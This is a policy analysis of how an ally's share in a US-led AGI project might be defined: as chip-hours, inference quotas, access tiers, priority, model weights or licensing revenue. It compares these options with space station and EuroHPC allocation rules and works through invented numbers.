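# What an ally's share of an AGI project could consist of

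## What there is to share, and how the space station shares research time

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks that people can do, and more cheaply. Private companies, most of them American or Chinese, are trying to build it. Some researchers would prefer that states build it together, and the research organisation Forethought has published a proposal for an international project. If the United States led such a project and its allies joined, the United States would be the host state, with legal power over the data centres, the staff and the model. The allies would contribute money, and perhaps electricity, engineers or chip-making equipment, and their parliaments would ask what they were getting in return.

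An ally that pays 5% of an AGI project's cost could receive a yearly payment from what the project earns by licensing its model, much as a shareholder with 5% of a company receives 5% of the dividends. But a government may care less about the payment than about the AI. It could ask for computing time on the project's machines, a set amount of the model's work each year, access to the strongest version, each new version before other countries get it, or a copy of the model. These are six possible entitlements, meaning things an ally may claim in return for its contribution, and 5% means something different for each, or nothing at all. Some people think it is futile to work out shares, because the value of AGI goes to whoever leads and cannot be divided. Votes are a separate matter, since a state can have a large say in a project and a small share of its output, or the reverse.

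### Chips, tokens and weights

An AGI project would spend most of its computing time on training and inference. To train a model, computers work through huge amounts of text and other data and adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or work from it. Both need AI chips, specialised processors that only a few companies can design or manufacture. The basic unit of computing time is the chip-hour, one chip running for one hour.

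Computing time used for training is not available for inference. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) notes that more computing in training generally produces a more capable model, and that more computing at the time of use also improves results in mathematics and general reasoning. The host of a project therefore always has a choice between a better model later and more work from the present one, and an ally with a claim on the machines has an interest in how the host chooses.

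Models read and write text in tokens, which are pieces about the size of a short word, and companies that sell access to a model commonly charge by the token. Dennis and colleagues equate 15 trillion tokens, the size of some of the largest known training datasets, with about 128 million books, which works out to a little under 120,000 tokens per book.

The trained model is a file of learned numbers, called weights. Copying the file costs almost nothing and leaves the original unchanged. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model without permission, but the weights are useless without chips.

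### The station's percentages

States have had to settle a similar question for the International Space Station, which the United States, Russia, Europe, Japan and Canada built together. NASA, the American space agency, leads the partnership, and in 1998 it signed a memorandum of understanding (MoU) with each of the other partners. Russia keeps nearly everything that its own part of the station provides. The other four partners pool the rest, and NASA and the European Space Agency's *Memorandum of Understanding* sets out how the four divide it. NASA and the Government of Japan's *MoU on Space Station Cooperation* (1998) and NASA and the Canadian Space Agency's *MoU on Space Station Cooperation* (1998) give the same percentages.

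| Partner | Power and crew time for research | Space in the European laboratory | Space in the Japanese laboratory | Space in NASA's laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 76.6% | 46.7% | 46.7% | 97.7% |
| Japan | 12.8% | none | 51% | none |
| Europe | 8.3% | 51% | none | none |
| Canada | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

The columns for space show that Europe keeps barely half of the laboratory it built. A laboratory in orbit is useless without power, cooling and a robotic arm to service it, which NASA and Canada provide. Europe and Japan give up space in their laboratories in return. The agreed figures also take account of NASA's work in managing the whole programme.

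The partners divide power and crew time differently. They first set aside whatever the station needs to keep running, which the memoranda call housekeeping, and then apply the percentages to the remainder. A partner may use its share anywhere on the station, so Europe can use its crew hours on an experiment in an American module. When the partners drew up the rules, they rationed power and crew time because they expected both to be short, and left other resources, including cooling, data handling and spacewalks, open to everyone without allocation.

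Each of the four partners bears the same percentage of the station's common running costs as it receives of the resources, so Europe covers 8.3% of the costs and gets 8.3% of the resources. The partners agreed to keep cash payments between them low and to settle their shares by doing work for the station where they can. An ally that pays 5% of the costs of an AGI project would presumably hope for a similar arrangement.

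Each partner largely decides how to use its share. It files a plan five years ahead, and the plan is approved automatically if it stays within the partner's allocation and does not conflict with another partner's plan, subject to a few provisions of the treaty that takes precedence over the memoranda. ESA does not have to persuade NASA that a European experiment is worth doing. A partner can also barter or sell spare hours and keep the proceeds.

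### From a percentage to hours

NASA plans crew work by increment, a period of about six months between crew rotations. No public figure for the four partners' total is needed to see what Europe gets, because two American numbers are enough to work it out. ISS National Lab (2022), which runs the part of the American share that is open to outside researchers, expected 650 crew hours per increment. Its part is about half of NASA's. Hence:

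- NASA's hours: 650 × 2 = 1,300
- hours for all four partners: 1,300 ÷ 0.766 ≈ 1,697
- Europe's hours: 1,697 × 0.083 ≈ 141

By the same calculation, Japan gets about 217 hours and Canada 39. Europe's 141 hours amount to between five and six hours of astronaut time a week.

ESA's *ISS Community Briefing* (2025), a presentation to researchers that October, gives the agency's planning figure for 2025 to 2029 as 280 crew hours a year, or 140 per half-year. This independent figure matches the one above to within an hour, which is partly luck because the two numbers date from different years and the National Lab's "half" is approximate. The match is still good evidence that planners use the percentage in the memorandum.

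The fixed percentage yields a number of hours that varies from year to year. The National Lab's allocation was 737 hours in fiscal 2020 and 1,250 in fiscal 2021. ISS National Lab attributes such swings mainly to the number of astronauts aboard.

### Four tests for a unit of sharing

Astronaut time is easy to divide, and the reasons can be turned into questions about anything else an ally might receive.

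1. *Can the unit be counted?* Both sides can log an hour of crew time and agree on the total. Hours are also interchangeable, near enough: Europe has no claim to particular hours, any 141 will do, and that is why partners can swap them for other things. A promise of "fair access to the crew" would have left the agencies arguing about whether NASA had kept it.

2. *Does giving it to one party leave less for the others?* An astronaut who is tending a European furnace is not tending a Japanese one. Crew time is in this sense a rival good, and it is scarce, so a percentage of it is worth negotiating over. ITER, the fusion reactor that seven members are building in southern France, works differently: the members divide the costs, but each of them may use all of the know-how that comes out. Knowledge can be copied, so a member that takes the whole of it leaves the whole of it for the rest.

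3. *Does half the share bring about half the value?* For crew time the answer is roughly yes, because most hours do comparable work and because one partner's experiment does not spoil another's. A protein crystal that Europe grows is no less useful to Europe if Japan has grown one too.

4. *Can the ally keep it if the host objects?* Here the station gives a less comfortable answer.

The third test needs some care, since proportionality on the station is only approximate. In 2025, ESA considered how it would cope with American budget cuts. In one scenario, it would have about 1,500 kg of cargo, half of what it had planned, and 600 crew hours, enough for around 60% of its planned research. In a harsher scenario, 650 kg and 540 hours would still be enough for around 50%. Half of the research would thus need less than a quarter of the planned cargo, because an agency under pressure drops the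 heavy experiments and keeps the light ones. Output can also rise while crew hours fall. ISS National Lab's *In-Orbit Activities*, its report for fiscal 2025, records 115 payloads delivered to the station, the most ever, in a year when the lab's use of crew time fell from 791 hours to 575. The fall was partly due to automation, commercial research facilities and the end of experiments on rodents, which take a lot of tending.

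A share can also be worth less than its size suggests if its holder lacks something else needed to use it. In fiscal 2021 the National Lab used only 76% of its crew hours and 42% of its cargo allowance because it had no more experiments ready to fly.

None of this breaks the third test, which requires only rough proportion. A good would fail it badly if half a share were worth almost nothing, which can happen when the value lies in having more than others or having it sooner. Economists call such goods positional. A head start is an example, since two runners cannot each have half of it.

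On the fourth test, Europe's percentage has held for more than 25 years. ESA still gave it as 8.3% in an October 2025 briefing to its researchers. But NASA largely controls the total being shared, and ESA said in the same briefing that NASA was cutting the station's research and operations funding by at least half. NASA planned to fly fewer astronauts and fewer cargo ships, lengthen missions from six months to eight, and halve the stock of temperature-controlled storage that biological samples need. ESA described its own planning as "severely impacted".

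NASA later dropped one of these measures. SpaceNews' *NASA retaining six-month ISS missions*, from May 2026, reports that the agency had returned to six-month missions and moved up the next crew's launch. This was good news for Europe, but the decision was again American. NASA had also cut the planned crew to three early in the station's life. A task group of the US National Research Council found that this left 20 hours a week for science, as The Scientist's *Science could suffer on ISS* reported. The largest reduction is still ahead. The US Congress's auditor describes NASA's plan to retire the station in 2030 and bring it down (GAO 2026), after which Europe's 8.3% share would give it no research time.

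NASA was short of money in these cases, not trying to punish Europe, and its own researchers lost hours too. A host that wanted to put pressure on one partner would be a harder case, but the station's partners have some protection against that. The board that coordinates the station aims for consensus, and its American chair may decide most operational matters when consensus fails, but the board cannot change the shares that the memoranda grant. During a dispute, a partner may also refuse to carry out the board's decision on the modules it built. Europe therefore has something to withhold, because it owns its laboratory. Whether an ally in an AGI project would own anything comparable depends on what it contributes and where that equipment is located.

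### Six units in three classes

In a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, Dennis and colleagues sort the ways of sharing AI's benefits into three classes. A state or company can share the resources used to make AI, such as computing power, data and skilled people. It can share access to finished systems through applications, through an API (a channel through which a customer's software sends requests to the model), or by releasing models for anyone to download. It can also share the financial proceeds. In their summary of the report, Clare, Manning and Dennis mention company pledges to give away profits above some threshold, a global fund, and a scheme that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends across countries.

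The six things an ally might receive fit into these classes as follows.

| Unit | What the ally receives | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time | Chip-hours, to use for its own purposes | Resources |
| Inference quota | A set amount of the model's output over a period | Access |
| Access tier | Membership of a class of users who may use a given model or version | Access |
| Priority | New capabilities, or the results of their use, before others get them | Access |
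| Model weights | A copy of the model | Access |
| Licensing money | A portion of what the project earns | Financial proceeds |

Weights are hard to classify as either access or a resource. The GovAI report counts downloadable models as a form of access, which makes sense when a company publishes a model for everyone. A copy that the host gives to one allied government is closer to a resource, because the ally can modify it and build on it as well as use it.

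The classification also comes from a discussion with a different purpose. Much of the GovAI report concerns low- and middle-income countries, which would receive a benefit without having paid for it, and some of its judgements reverse when the recipient is a paying partner. Dennis and colleagues count it as an advantage of cloud computing, where the user rents distant machines, that access can be "granted, adjusted, or withdrawn as needed". A donor would agree, but an ally that has paid 5% of the cost would see possible withdrawal as a risk, and the fourth test supports that view. The report also lists coercion among the dangers of benefit sharing.

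Clare and colleagues make two other observations that apply directly to allies. First, one resource may be worth little without the others. Chips do little for a country where nobody can use them, much as crew hours do little for a laboratory with no experiment ready. Second, they note in their summary that money leaves the recipient the most freedom but may do nothing to satisfy its wish to take part in developing AI.

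### A worked example

The same invented numbers are used below to compare all six units. They are not a forecast of what an AGI project would cost or earn. In this example, the project has one million chips. Half serve users (inference), and the other half train new models and run experiments. The project has annual sales of $200 billion and annual profit of $20 billion. One ally has a 5% share.

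A 5% share of all the computing time is 50,000 chips running around the clock, or 438 million chip-hours a year. If the agreement covers only the chips that serve users, the share falls to 25,000 chips, or 219 million chip-hours a year. A 5% share of sales is $10 billion a year, and 5% of profit is $1 billion.

So if a treaty promised an ally only "5% of the computing", the host could defend a reading that halved the ally's share, and if it promised only "5% of the money", the host could defend one that cut the share to a tenth of its size. The station's housekeeping rule shows another way the share could shrink. If the host first set aside a tenth of the chips for maintenance and safety testing, the ally would get 45,000 chips instead of 50,000, with the percentage unchanged. The station memoranda partly address this by defining housekeeping and committing every partner to keep it small,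 but they don't set a numerical limit.

An inference quota would express the 25,000 serving chips as a number of tokens, which depends on the model. The example gives no figure for the other three units, because an ally is either in an access tier or outside it, a place in a queue can't be divided into twentieths, and a copy of the weights is the same file whether the ally paid 5% or 50%.

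## A share of the capacity: chip-hours and inference quotas

The best argument for dividing AGI the way the space station's partners divide crew time is that the model needs hardware to run, and the project has limited chips and power on any given day. While a chip is checking building permits for Japan, it can't be used to search for antibiotics for the United States.

Nobody could add to the supply quickly. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) estimates that a cluster of one million H100s, an NVIDIA chip that AI companies have used widely, would draw about a gigawatt of power and cost between $10 billion and $100 billion. The project in the worked example also has a million chips, so an ally with a 5% share would claim roughly 50 megawatts of electricity and the machines that run on it, which both sides can meter.

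AGI in use would then be a workforce of limited size. A government that directs 5% of it gets about 5% of the work, whatever the other 95% is doing. Halving the share might reduce its value by less than half, because a government with fewer hours would use them for its most urgent jobs, much as ESA planned to keep its light experiments and drop the heavy ones. Training is the main exception, because a training run with half the computing usually produces a weaker model, and if nobody wants that model, the ally has wasted its hours.

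### Time on the machines or work from the model

An ally that receives chip-hours gets time on the hardware and decides what to load onto it. It can run an open model, adapt one to its own language and laws, or train a new one. The ally needs engineers and a model, because chip-hours alone do not include access to the project's model, but it has a good deal of freedom, and the host has no particular reason to look at what it is working on.

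An inference quota lets an ally use the project's model and nothing else. The ally sends requests, the model answers them, and the tokens count against the quota, so even a ministry with no AI engineers could use one. But the host can have the model refuse certain requests, and it may be able to log every request, since they all pass through its machines. A health ministry might accept this, though a trade ministry preparing for talks with Washington would be reluctant to draft its negotiating position with the model. The ally also has to trust that the host is running the model it promised.

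The choice of unit also determines who gains when software improves. In April 2026 NVIDIA published results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark in which companies run the same models under the same rules. Its GB300 chip produced 8,064 tokens a second with DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, up from 2,907 six months earlier. The gain came from better software on the same chips. An ally with chip-hours would have got almost 2.8 times as much work at no extra cost, provided it installed the new software. An ally with a quota would have got the same amount of work as before, and the host could have supplied it using 36% as many chips.

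The quota is the better unit if the project replaces its model with one that takes more computing per token and the quota covers the new model. The ally then still receives the same number of tokens, and the host has to find the extra chips.

### From chip-hours to tokens

In the worked example, the ally's 438 million chip-hours a year come from 50,000 chips, half of which serve users. If each of those 25,000 chips generates 1,000 tokens a second, the ally's quota is 25 million tokens a second, enough to run 250,000 agents at 100 tokens a second each.

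An agent here means a copy of the model that works through a task on its own. At 100 tokens a second, it writes about a book's worth of text every 20 minutes. Running around the clock, 250,000 agents work as many hours a week as about a million people with 40-hour weeks, though an agent may get more or less done in an hour than a person. Over a year, the quota comes to 788 trillion tokens.

Instead of a quota, the ally could take money and buy tokens. If the example's $200 billion in sales all came from its 500,000 serving chips, the average price would be about $12.70 per million tokens, and the ally's quota would be worth $10 billion a year, the same as 5% of sales. The two stop being equivalent when capacity runs short, because a quota gives the ally a claim on the tokens themselves, whereas with money it can buy only what the project is willing to sell, perhaps after American customers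 have taken what they want.

The rates of 1,000 tokens a second per chip and 100 per agent are assumptions. Real rates vary greatly, and an agreement that didn't account for why they vary would give the host a lot of latitude over how much the ally actually receives.

The number of chips needed to fill an ally's quota depends partly on how much of the model is used for each token, because the chips must read that part from memory. Many models use only a small part at a time. *InferenceX Articles* (2026), from the AI hardware testing firm SemiAnalysis, gives the example of GLM-5, which has 744 billion learned numbers but uses only about 42 billion of them per token. Llama 3.1 405B, an older open model, uses all of its 405 billion every time. NVIDIA reports that a GB300 chip produced 8,064 tokens a second with DeepSeek-R1, which also uses only part of its numbers per token, and 259 with Llama.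 At those rates, a quota of 25 million tokens a second would take about 3,100 chips with DeepSeek-R1 and 96,500 with Llama.

Servers save time by batching requests, which means processing many together so that each reading of the model's weights serves all of them. Each chip then produces more tokens in total, but each user waits longer for the next one. In one configuration, SemiAnalysis found that raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut the output of each chip from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second. At those rates, 25,000 chips could run 5.9 million agents at the slower speed or 19,000 at the faster one. A quota that specifies only a number of tokens lets the host deliver them at the slower speed, using about a thirtieth as many chips.

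**Reasoning effort.** Many models write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users can often choose how long it should be. This mainly affects how many tokens an answer takes, not how many a chip produces. A model that reasons ten times as long uses up a quota ten times as fast. The tokens also tend to cost more. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du 2026), a study of AI model prices, puts the average price of reasoning models at 31.5 times that of non-reasoning models. If the host could raise the default effort, it could reduce the number of answers every ally gets from its quota without changing the quota set in the treaty.

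**What counts as a token.** Models read text as well as write it, and an agent on a long job rereads its notes at every step. In SemiAnalysis's newest test, which replays real programming work by AI agents, the median request contains 140,000 tokens of input. Up to 99.2% of that input, in the median case, is text that the system has already processed and can keep in storage. Such a request would use 140,000 tokens of the ally's quota if all input counted, but only about 1,100 if stored text were excluded. One line in an annex to the agreement would determine which of these counts applies, a difference of more than a hundredfold.

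**Peak demand.** The 25 million tokens a second is an average. If the ally's offices used their whole daily allowance within eight working hours, they would need 75,000 serving chips during those hours. That is 50,000 more than average use requires, and someone would have to own them. Time zones help a little, since the working day in Tokyo falls during the American night. Still, a quota needs a maximum rate as well as a yearly total, much as factories' electricity contracts often charge separately for energy and peak load.

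Crew time has none of these complications, because it is simply measured in hours. Chip-hours are nearly as easy to count if the agreement names the type of chip. Tokens are also easy to count, but the count means little unless the agreement also specifies the model, the speed, how input tokens are counted and the peak usage allowed.

### How 1,000 tokens a second compares with published speeds

NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists results from the next MLPerf round, version 6.1. The table gives these results per chip and adds the April result for Llama. In the ordinary setting each user must get at least 12.5 tokens a second, and in the fast setting at least 67. Vera Rubin is NVIDIA's successor to the GB300, and its results are previews.

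| Model and setting | Chip | Tokens a second per chip | Output of 25,000 chips, tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, server setting | GB300 | 259 | 6.5 million |
| *Worked example* | *not specified* | *1,000* | *25 million* |
| DeepSeek-R1, fast | GB300 | about 3,600 | 90 million |
| DeepSeek-R1, ordinary | GB300 | about 7,000 | 175 million |
| DeepSeek-R1, fast | Vera Rubin | about 9,100 | 227 million |
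| DeepSeek-R1, ordinary | Vera Rubin | about 16,300 | 408 million |

The assumption of 1,000 is lower than most of these numbers because the example's agents run at 100 tokens a second. That is faster than even the fast setting requires, and output per chip drops steeply at such speeds. With GLM-5, SemiAnalysis measured about 240 tokens a second per GB300 chip when each user was getting 154. For models of this size, 1,000 tokens a second per chip is therefore a reasonable middle value when each agent gets 100.

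Nobody knows how far this carries over to AGI. Vendors tune their systems for benchmarks, and DeepSeek-R1 dates from early 2025. A model that can do essentially all economically useful work might be much larger, in which case even 259 could be optimistic, or engineers might find a way to make it small. The output from the ally's chips differs by a factor of more than 60 between the top and bottom rows of the table, so an ally has good reason to settle its share in chips or percentages before anyone knows what the model will look like, and to convert to tokens later.

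### A fixed amount or a fixed percentage

Suppose an ally has a right to 50,000 chips and the project grows from one million chips to three million. The ally's share of the capacity falls from 5% to 1.7%. The ally still has a right to as many chips as before, but the host has far more.

Falling costs have the opposite effect, because they let the same chips or money produce more work. In the most recent measurement, from March 2026, Du found that prices have halved every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models (a fall of about 47% a year) and every 1.55 years for the middle class (about 36% a year). He found no steady fall for flagship models, the best that each company sells. A constant rate of decline explains only about 3% of the variation in their prices, which he attributes to the premium for reasoning.

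Other estimates are higher because they measure the cost of reaching a given level of ability. This cost falls faster than the price of a token because a new small model can often match last year's large one. *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, puts the fall at five to ten times a year. Epoch AI cautions that developers train many small models on the output of larger ones, and that such models do especially well on benchmarks but are more brittle in general. It adds that the trend might slow, since models below a certain size may be too small for demanding work.

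An ally in an AGI project would mostly want the flagship model, the one class where prices have not reliably fallen. Similarly, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that much of the recent progress on benchmarks has come from models that cost more to run. An ally with a fixed amount of capacity can thus expect to get more and more work at the level of ability it started with, but it can't count on more work from the newest model.

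The three obvious ways of writing the entitlement lead to very different results. Suppose the project triples and each chip's output doubles. The doubling is roughly what 1.1 years of decline at Du's fastest rate would suggest if prices follow costs.

| What the treaty promises | Tokens a second at the start | Tokens a second afterwards | Share of the project's output afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
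| A number of tokens | 25 million | 25 million | 0.8% |
| A number of serving chips | 25 million | 50 million | 1.7% |
| A percentage of serving capacity | 25 million | 150 million | 5% |

The number of chips in the second row also needs a definition. The ally's output doubles only if the gain comes from better software, or if the host replaces the ally's chips when it replaces its own. Otherwise the ally will still have 25,000 old chips after the host has upgraded the rest.

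A percentage share gives the ally a claim on chips that nobody has bought yet. If the ally paid for 5% of the first million chips and nothing towards the next two million, the other partners would be paying for the growth in its allocation. They would presumably ask it to contribute to the expansion or accept a smaller share. A percentage also doesn't protect the ally if the project shrinks or the host moves serving chips into training. An ally worried about both could ask for 5% or 25,000 serving chips, whichever is more. The host would then bear all of the risk, and would probably want a higher contribution in return.

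### How Europe divides its supercomputers

European countries have dealt with the same problem on a smaller scale. The European Union and a group of participating states buy supercomputers together through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. Under the 2021 version of its founding regulation, when EuroHPC upgrades a machine, the Union keeps its share of the original capacity and gets a share of the added capacity in proportion to what it pays towards the upgrade. Under the same rule, an ally in the worked example that paid nothing for the expansion would keep its 50,000 chips, or 1.7% of the larger project. If it paid 2% of the cost of the two million new chips, it would get 40,000 more and have 3%.

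Under that regulation, the Union's access time on each machine is "directly proportional" to its financial contribution, up to 50% for the largest machines and 35% for mid-range ones. The host state, or group of host states, gets the rest and divides it as it likes. The budgets match these caps. Slides by Wood (2025), in *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking*, show the Union contributing €283.9 million of the €567.8 million cost of buying the largest class of machines (50%) and €53.6 million of the €153.1 million for mid-range machines and upgrades (35%).

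The best-known of these machines is LUMI, in Kajaani, Finland. Eleven countries host it, according to LUMI: Finland, Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Iceland, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Sweden and Switzerland. LUMI's *Resource allocation* states that half of the machine belongs to EuroHPC and half to the consortium of these countries, and that each country's share of the consortium's half depends on its contribution to the funding. Each country allocates its hours by its own rules, as it would on a national machine. LUMI meters use in hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips that do most AI work), ordinary processor time and storage.

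Some of the national shares in LUMI are public. Sweden has paid about 3.5% of the funding and has a corresponding share of the system, according to *LUMI Sweden*, a page from the Swedish supercomputing organisation NAISS. The Czech share is more than 2.2 million GPU-hours a year, according to *Europe's most powerful supercomputer is fully available*, from the Czech centre IT4Innovations, which regards LUMI as the most powerful supercomputer available in the country. The ally in the worked example would have 438 million chip-hours a year, about 200 times the Czech share, on newer chips. By June 2025, LUMI was in high demand, and nearly 7,000 users had consumed 140 million GPU-hours on it since it opened (LUMI 2025). The ally would have about three times that total in a single year.

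LUMI's successor for AI follows the same pattern. *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026), published by Norway's national supercomputing company, Sigma2, puts the Norwegian contribution at €20.4 million out of a total budget of more than €612 million. Norway pays 3.3% of the budget and gets just over 3% of the machine. That share has more computing power and storage than all of Olivia, the most powerful supercomputer in Norway. LUMI-AI should start operating in the second half of 2027.

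Some of the details would be useful to anyone drafting an agreement on AGI.

- No country owns particular chips in LUMI. Every user's jobs run across the whole system, so a country's hours don't go to waste when one rack breaks down, and the operator can keep the chips busy. An ally with secret work might prefer its own locked room, and would then lose some of this flexibility.

- EuroHPC does not divide its own half of LUMI by country. Researchers compete for it through peer review, and EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* opens the competition to users from all EU states and associated countries. Swedish researchers can therefore get more than Sweden's 3.5% if their proposals are good. An AGI project could likewise divide part of its capacity by contribution and hold the rest in a common pool.

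- Meters need auditors. In the EuroHPC regulation, the organisation that operates a machine must have a certified procedure for auditing costs and access times, and must report each January on the use of access time in the previous year. Even then the units take some care. Wood counts 145 million node-hours for the EuroHPC machines since 2021, and a node is a computer that may contain several GPUs, so nobody can compare that number directly with LUMI's GPU-hours.

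- Nobody's share is quite absolute. LUMI keeps a "director's share" for urgent computing, such as simulations during a pandemic or for national security. At the Union's request, the director of EuroHPC must also open the machines to emergencies and to work that the Union considers essential for its security and defence.

The EU has since extended the method to AI gigafactories, computing centres large enough to train and run very large models. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the Union pays up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing equipment. The participating states must at least match this, and a private consortium pays the rest along with the running costs. The Union and the states again receive access time in proportion to their contributions.

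The share of a gigafactory is based on capital cost only, while the share of the largest of the older EuroHPC machines is based on total cost, including operation. An ally that paid for 5% of the chips and none of the electricity would have a 5% share under the gigafactory rule and a smaller one under the EuroHPC rule. An agreement would therefore need to define "5% of the cost" as carefully as "5% of the computing".

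The Union can pay for a gigafactory in two ways. It can own its part of the computing equipment for at least five years, or it can commit in advance to buying a set value of access time. If it owns equipment and later hands it over to the consortium, the remaining value turns into access time. An ally in an AGI project could face the same choice.

Europe's experience is good evidence that states can divide machine time by contribution for years, but weaker evidence about AGI. The machines serve mainly civilian research, most of the members are in the EU, and disputes under the hosting agreements go to the EU's Court of Justice. The United States and its allies have no such court. LUMI's members also share only a machine and bring their own software, and no single program on LUMI is worth more than the computer itself.

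### What members would get in Belfield's partnership

Belfield has described a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for Frontier AI that would share a model as well as machines. Its members would be the United States, allies such as the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia, and leading Western companies. They would pool money to build very large clusters, probably inside the United States, with American agencies in charge of security. Members would decide on each new cluster separately, roughly every one to two years, so each could raise its stake gradually or stop.

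Members would receive two kinds of benefit, starting with access to the trained model. Belfield describes two ways to provide it. Users in all member countries could send requests to the partnership's central servers, which is safer because the weights stay in one place. Or the partnership could transfer the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which would adapt the model and serve local users under monitoring to prevent copying. He compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to nuclear power stations.

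The other benefit is hardware. Once the partnership has used its chips to train a model and moved on to the next generation, it could sell or pass on the old ones to the licensed organisations. Members would get physical chips, possibly on their own soil, but always a generation late. In the MLPerf results for DeepSeek-R1 in the ordinary setting, a Vera Rubin chip produces about 2.3 times as many tokens as a GB300, so a chip passed on after one generation would do a little under half the work of its replacement.

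Belfield gives no formula for how much access each member would get. He expects the United States to have the first and greatest access and to benefit most, and he points to the F-35 fighter programme, which placed partner countries in three tiers based on their financial contributions. An ally deciding whether to pay 5% most needs to know how much capacity it would get, since access to the central servers could mean anything from a login to 25 million tokens a second. The proposal could easily adopt EuroHPC's rule and give each member a percentage of the serving capacity of every cluster it helped to pay for.

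The missing formula becomes more important in the later stages of Belfield's proposal. If the partnership goes well, chip makers would sell the most advanced chips to it first, and perhaps eventually only to it. Today a government unhappy with its allocation can try to buy chips elsewhere. In those later stages it might have nowhere else to buy them, and its share in the partnership would be close to all the advanced capacity it could get.

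### Capacity without the best model, and the reverse

One objection to measuring an ally's share in capacity is that access to the model matters more than the amount of computing, since any rich country can buy or rent some chips. If the project's model can do work that no other model can, then 438 million chip-hours running a weaker model are a poor substitute, just as a thousand people who can't solve a mathematical problem don't add up to one who can. An inference quota avoids this problem because it includes access to the model, but only as long as the host keeps serving the ally its best version.

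The usual reply is that the best model is worth little without the chips to run it. Suppose the ally had a copy of the AGI model and 500 chips of its own. At 1,000 tokens a second per chip, it could run 5,000 agents. That would be enough for a few government departments and some research institutes, but far too few to make much difference to an economy. The ally with the quota could run 250,000. Many countries' own capacity is closer to the 500 chips. If the largest supercomputer in Norway, one of the richest countries in the world, has less capacity than 3% of one European machine, then most governments could not make much use of a free copy of the weights without time on someone else's hardware.

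Both arguments are right about some kinds of work. Epoch AI's estimate implies that, if the best model costs about as much to run each year as its predecessor did, an ally content with last year's level of ability can get roughly five to ten times as much work out of the same chips. Its 25,000 serving chips would support between 1.25 million and 2.5 million agents instead of 250,000. That is a good trade for translation, routine programming or processing benefit claims, but a bad one for an ally that has to find the flaws in its power grid's software before an attacker with the best model does.

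An ally should therefore be wary of giving up all its chip-hours for an inference quota, or the reverse. Some governments may try a version of this trade by offering data centres in return for access to models, and what they get depends on the terms of access. A more robust entitlement would combine the two by giving the ally chip-hours on machines where the project's current model is already installed. The weights could stay in the host's buildings. The ally would decide how fast its agents run and how long they reason, and it would keep the gains from better software. When demand was low, it could use the same chips for its own models. The agreement would still have to define "current", because the host's own agencies might already be using the next version.

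## A place in the queue: access tiers and priority in deployment

An ally can receive every token in its quota and still fall behind if the host's own companies use a better model. Some writers on AI policy therefore think an ally should first ask for access to the same model as the host, on the same day, and settle quantities afterwards.

In *Import Imperatives*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes this case for middle powers, rich countries such as Japan, Germany and Canada that don't build the most advanced models. He concedes that a country doesn't need the best of everything, just as few employers need the most talented people in the world. But he thinks AI is different because it may make competition so close that small differences in ability decide it. High-frequency traders already spend heavily to save microseconds. Whole industries could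 end up in that position, and so could governments, whose officials would have to handle lawsuits and regulatory filings that people had prepared with better models. Attackers may be using stolen models or models close to the best, so a country that defends itself with weaker ones starts at a disadvantage.

This argument is more convincing for some parts of a country than for others. A Japanese carmaker might feel a gap of a few months because it competes with American carmakers. Japanese hospitals and town halls mostly wouldn't, since they have no American rivals.

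*Cut Off* (Leicht, May 2026) predicts that access to the best models will soon be scarce. The first reason is the shortage of chips. Microsoft can sell another software licence at almost no cost, so it wants every customer it can get, but a company that serves an AI model needs more chips for each new user. A large market therefore gives a country less bargaining power than it did with software. Leicht also expects companies to restrict access to prevent misuse and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's output). Once the US government has a say in who gets a model, he expects it to use that power in unrelated disputes, such as trade talks.

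### Data centres in return for access

Leicht's remedy is a trade he calls compute-for-access. A country offers American AI companies a site, quick permits and perhaps cheap electricity for a large data centre. In return, the companies guarantee that country's market the same models they sell in the United States. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, he suggested offering a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years, since a big data centre realistically takes 18 to 24 months to build. Belfield's cluster of a million chips would draw about a gigawatt, so a single ally would host about as much hardware as the entire project in the worked example.

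The companies have reason to agree because they are short of chips for inference and may want to spread their data centres across several countries in case American voters turn against them. The data centre also gives the ally leverage, because the ally can cut off the electricity if the company breaks its promise, leaving investors with an expensive facility that can't run. If Washington tries to limit foreign access, the companies will lobby for an exception to protect their contracts and hardware abroad.

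Leicht would rather sign with companies than with the US government, because the government can reopen a deal over something unrelated. His example is the Technology Prosperity Deal between Britain and the United States. In December 2025 the American side brought food safety standards into the negotiations. But companies can back out too, as OpenAI did when it went back on its part of the data centre plans, citing copyright rules and energy prices.

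*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* also proposes that middle powers insist on the same commercial terms as American companies. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes a similar trade, in which a country offers public data, energy or preferential treatment to an American or Chinese company, but warns that such alignment gives the country no real agency. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends that middle powers keep enough capacity of their own, and enough freedom to switch suppliers, that they could withstand losing one source of AI.

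Leicht acknowledges that no deal yet contains such a guarantee, and that it would cover only what is on sale to ordinary American customers. Access to models that companies reserve for vetted users, or to whatever the US government uses, would depend mostly on whether the ally's firms and agencies met American security standards, including on ties to China. Tom Reed, who interviewed him, objected that the companies could do nothing if Washington ordered them to cut off access. Leicht replied that a model safe enough for every American firm is unlikely to raise serious security concerns in Britain or Japan. That is a good answer if the government restricts access only for security reasons, but in *Cut Off* he expects it to have other motives too.

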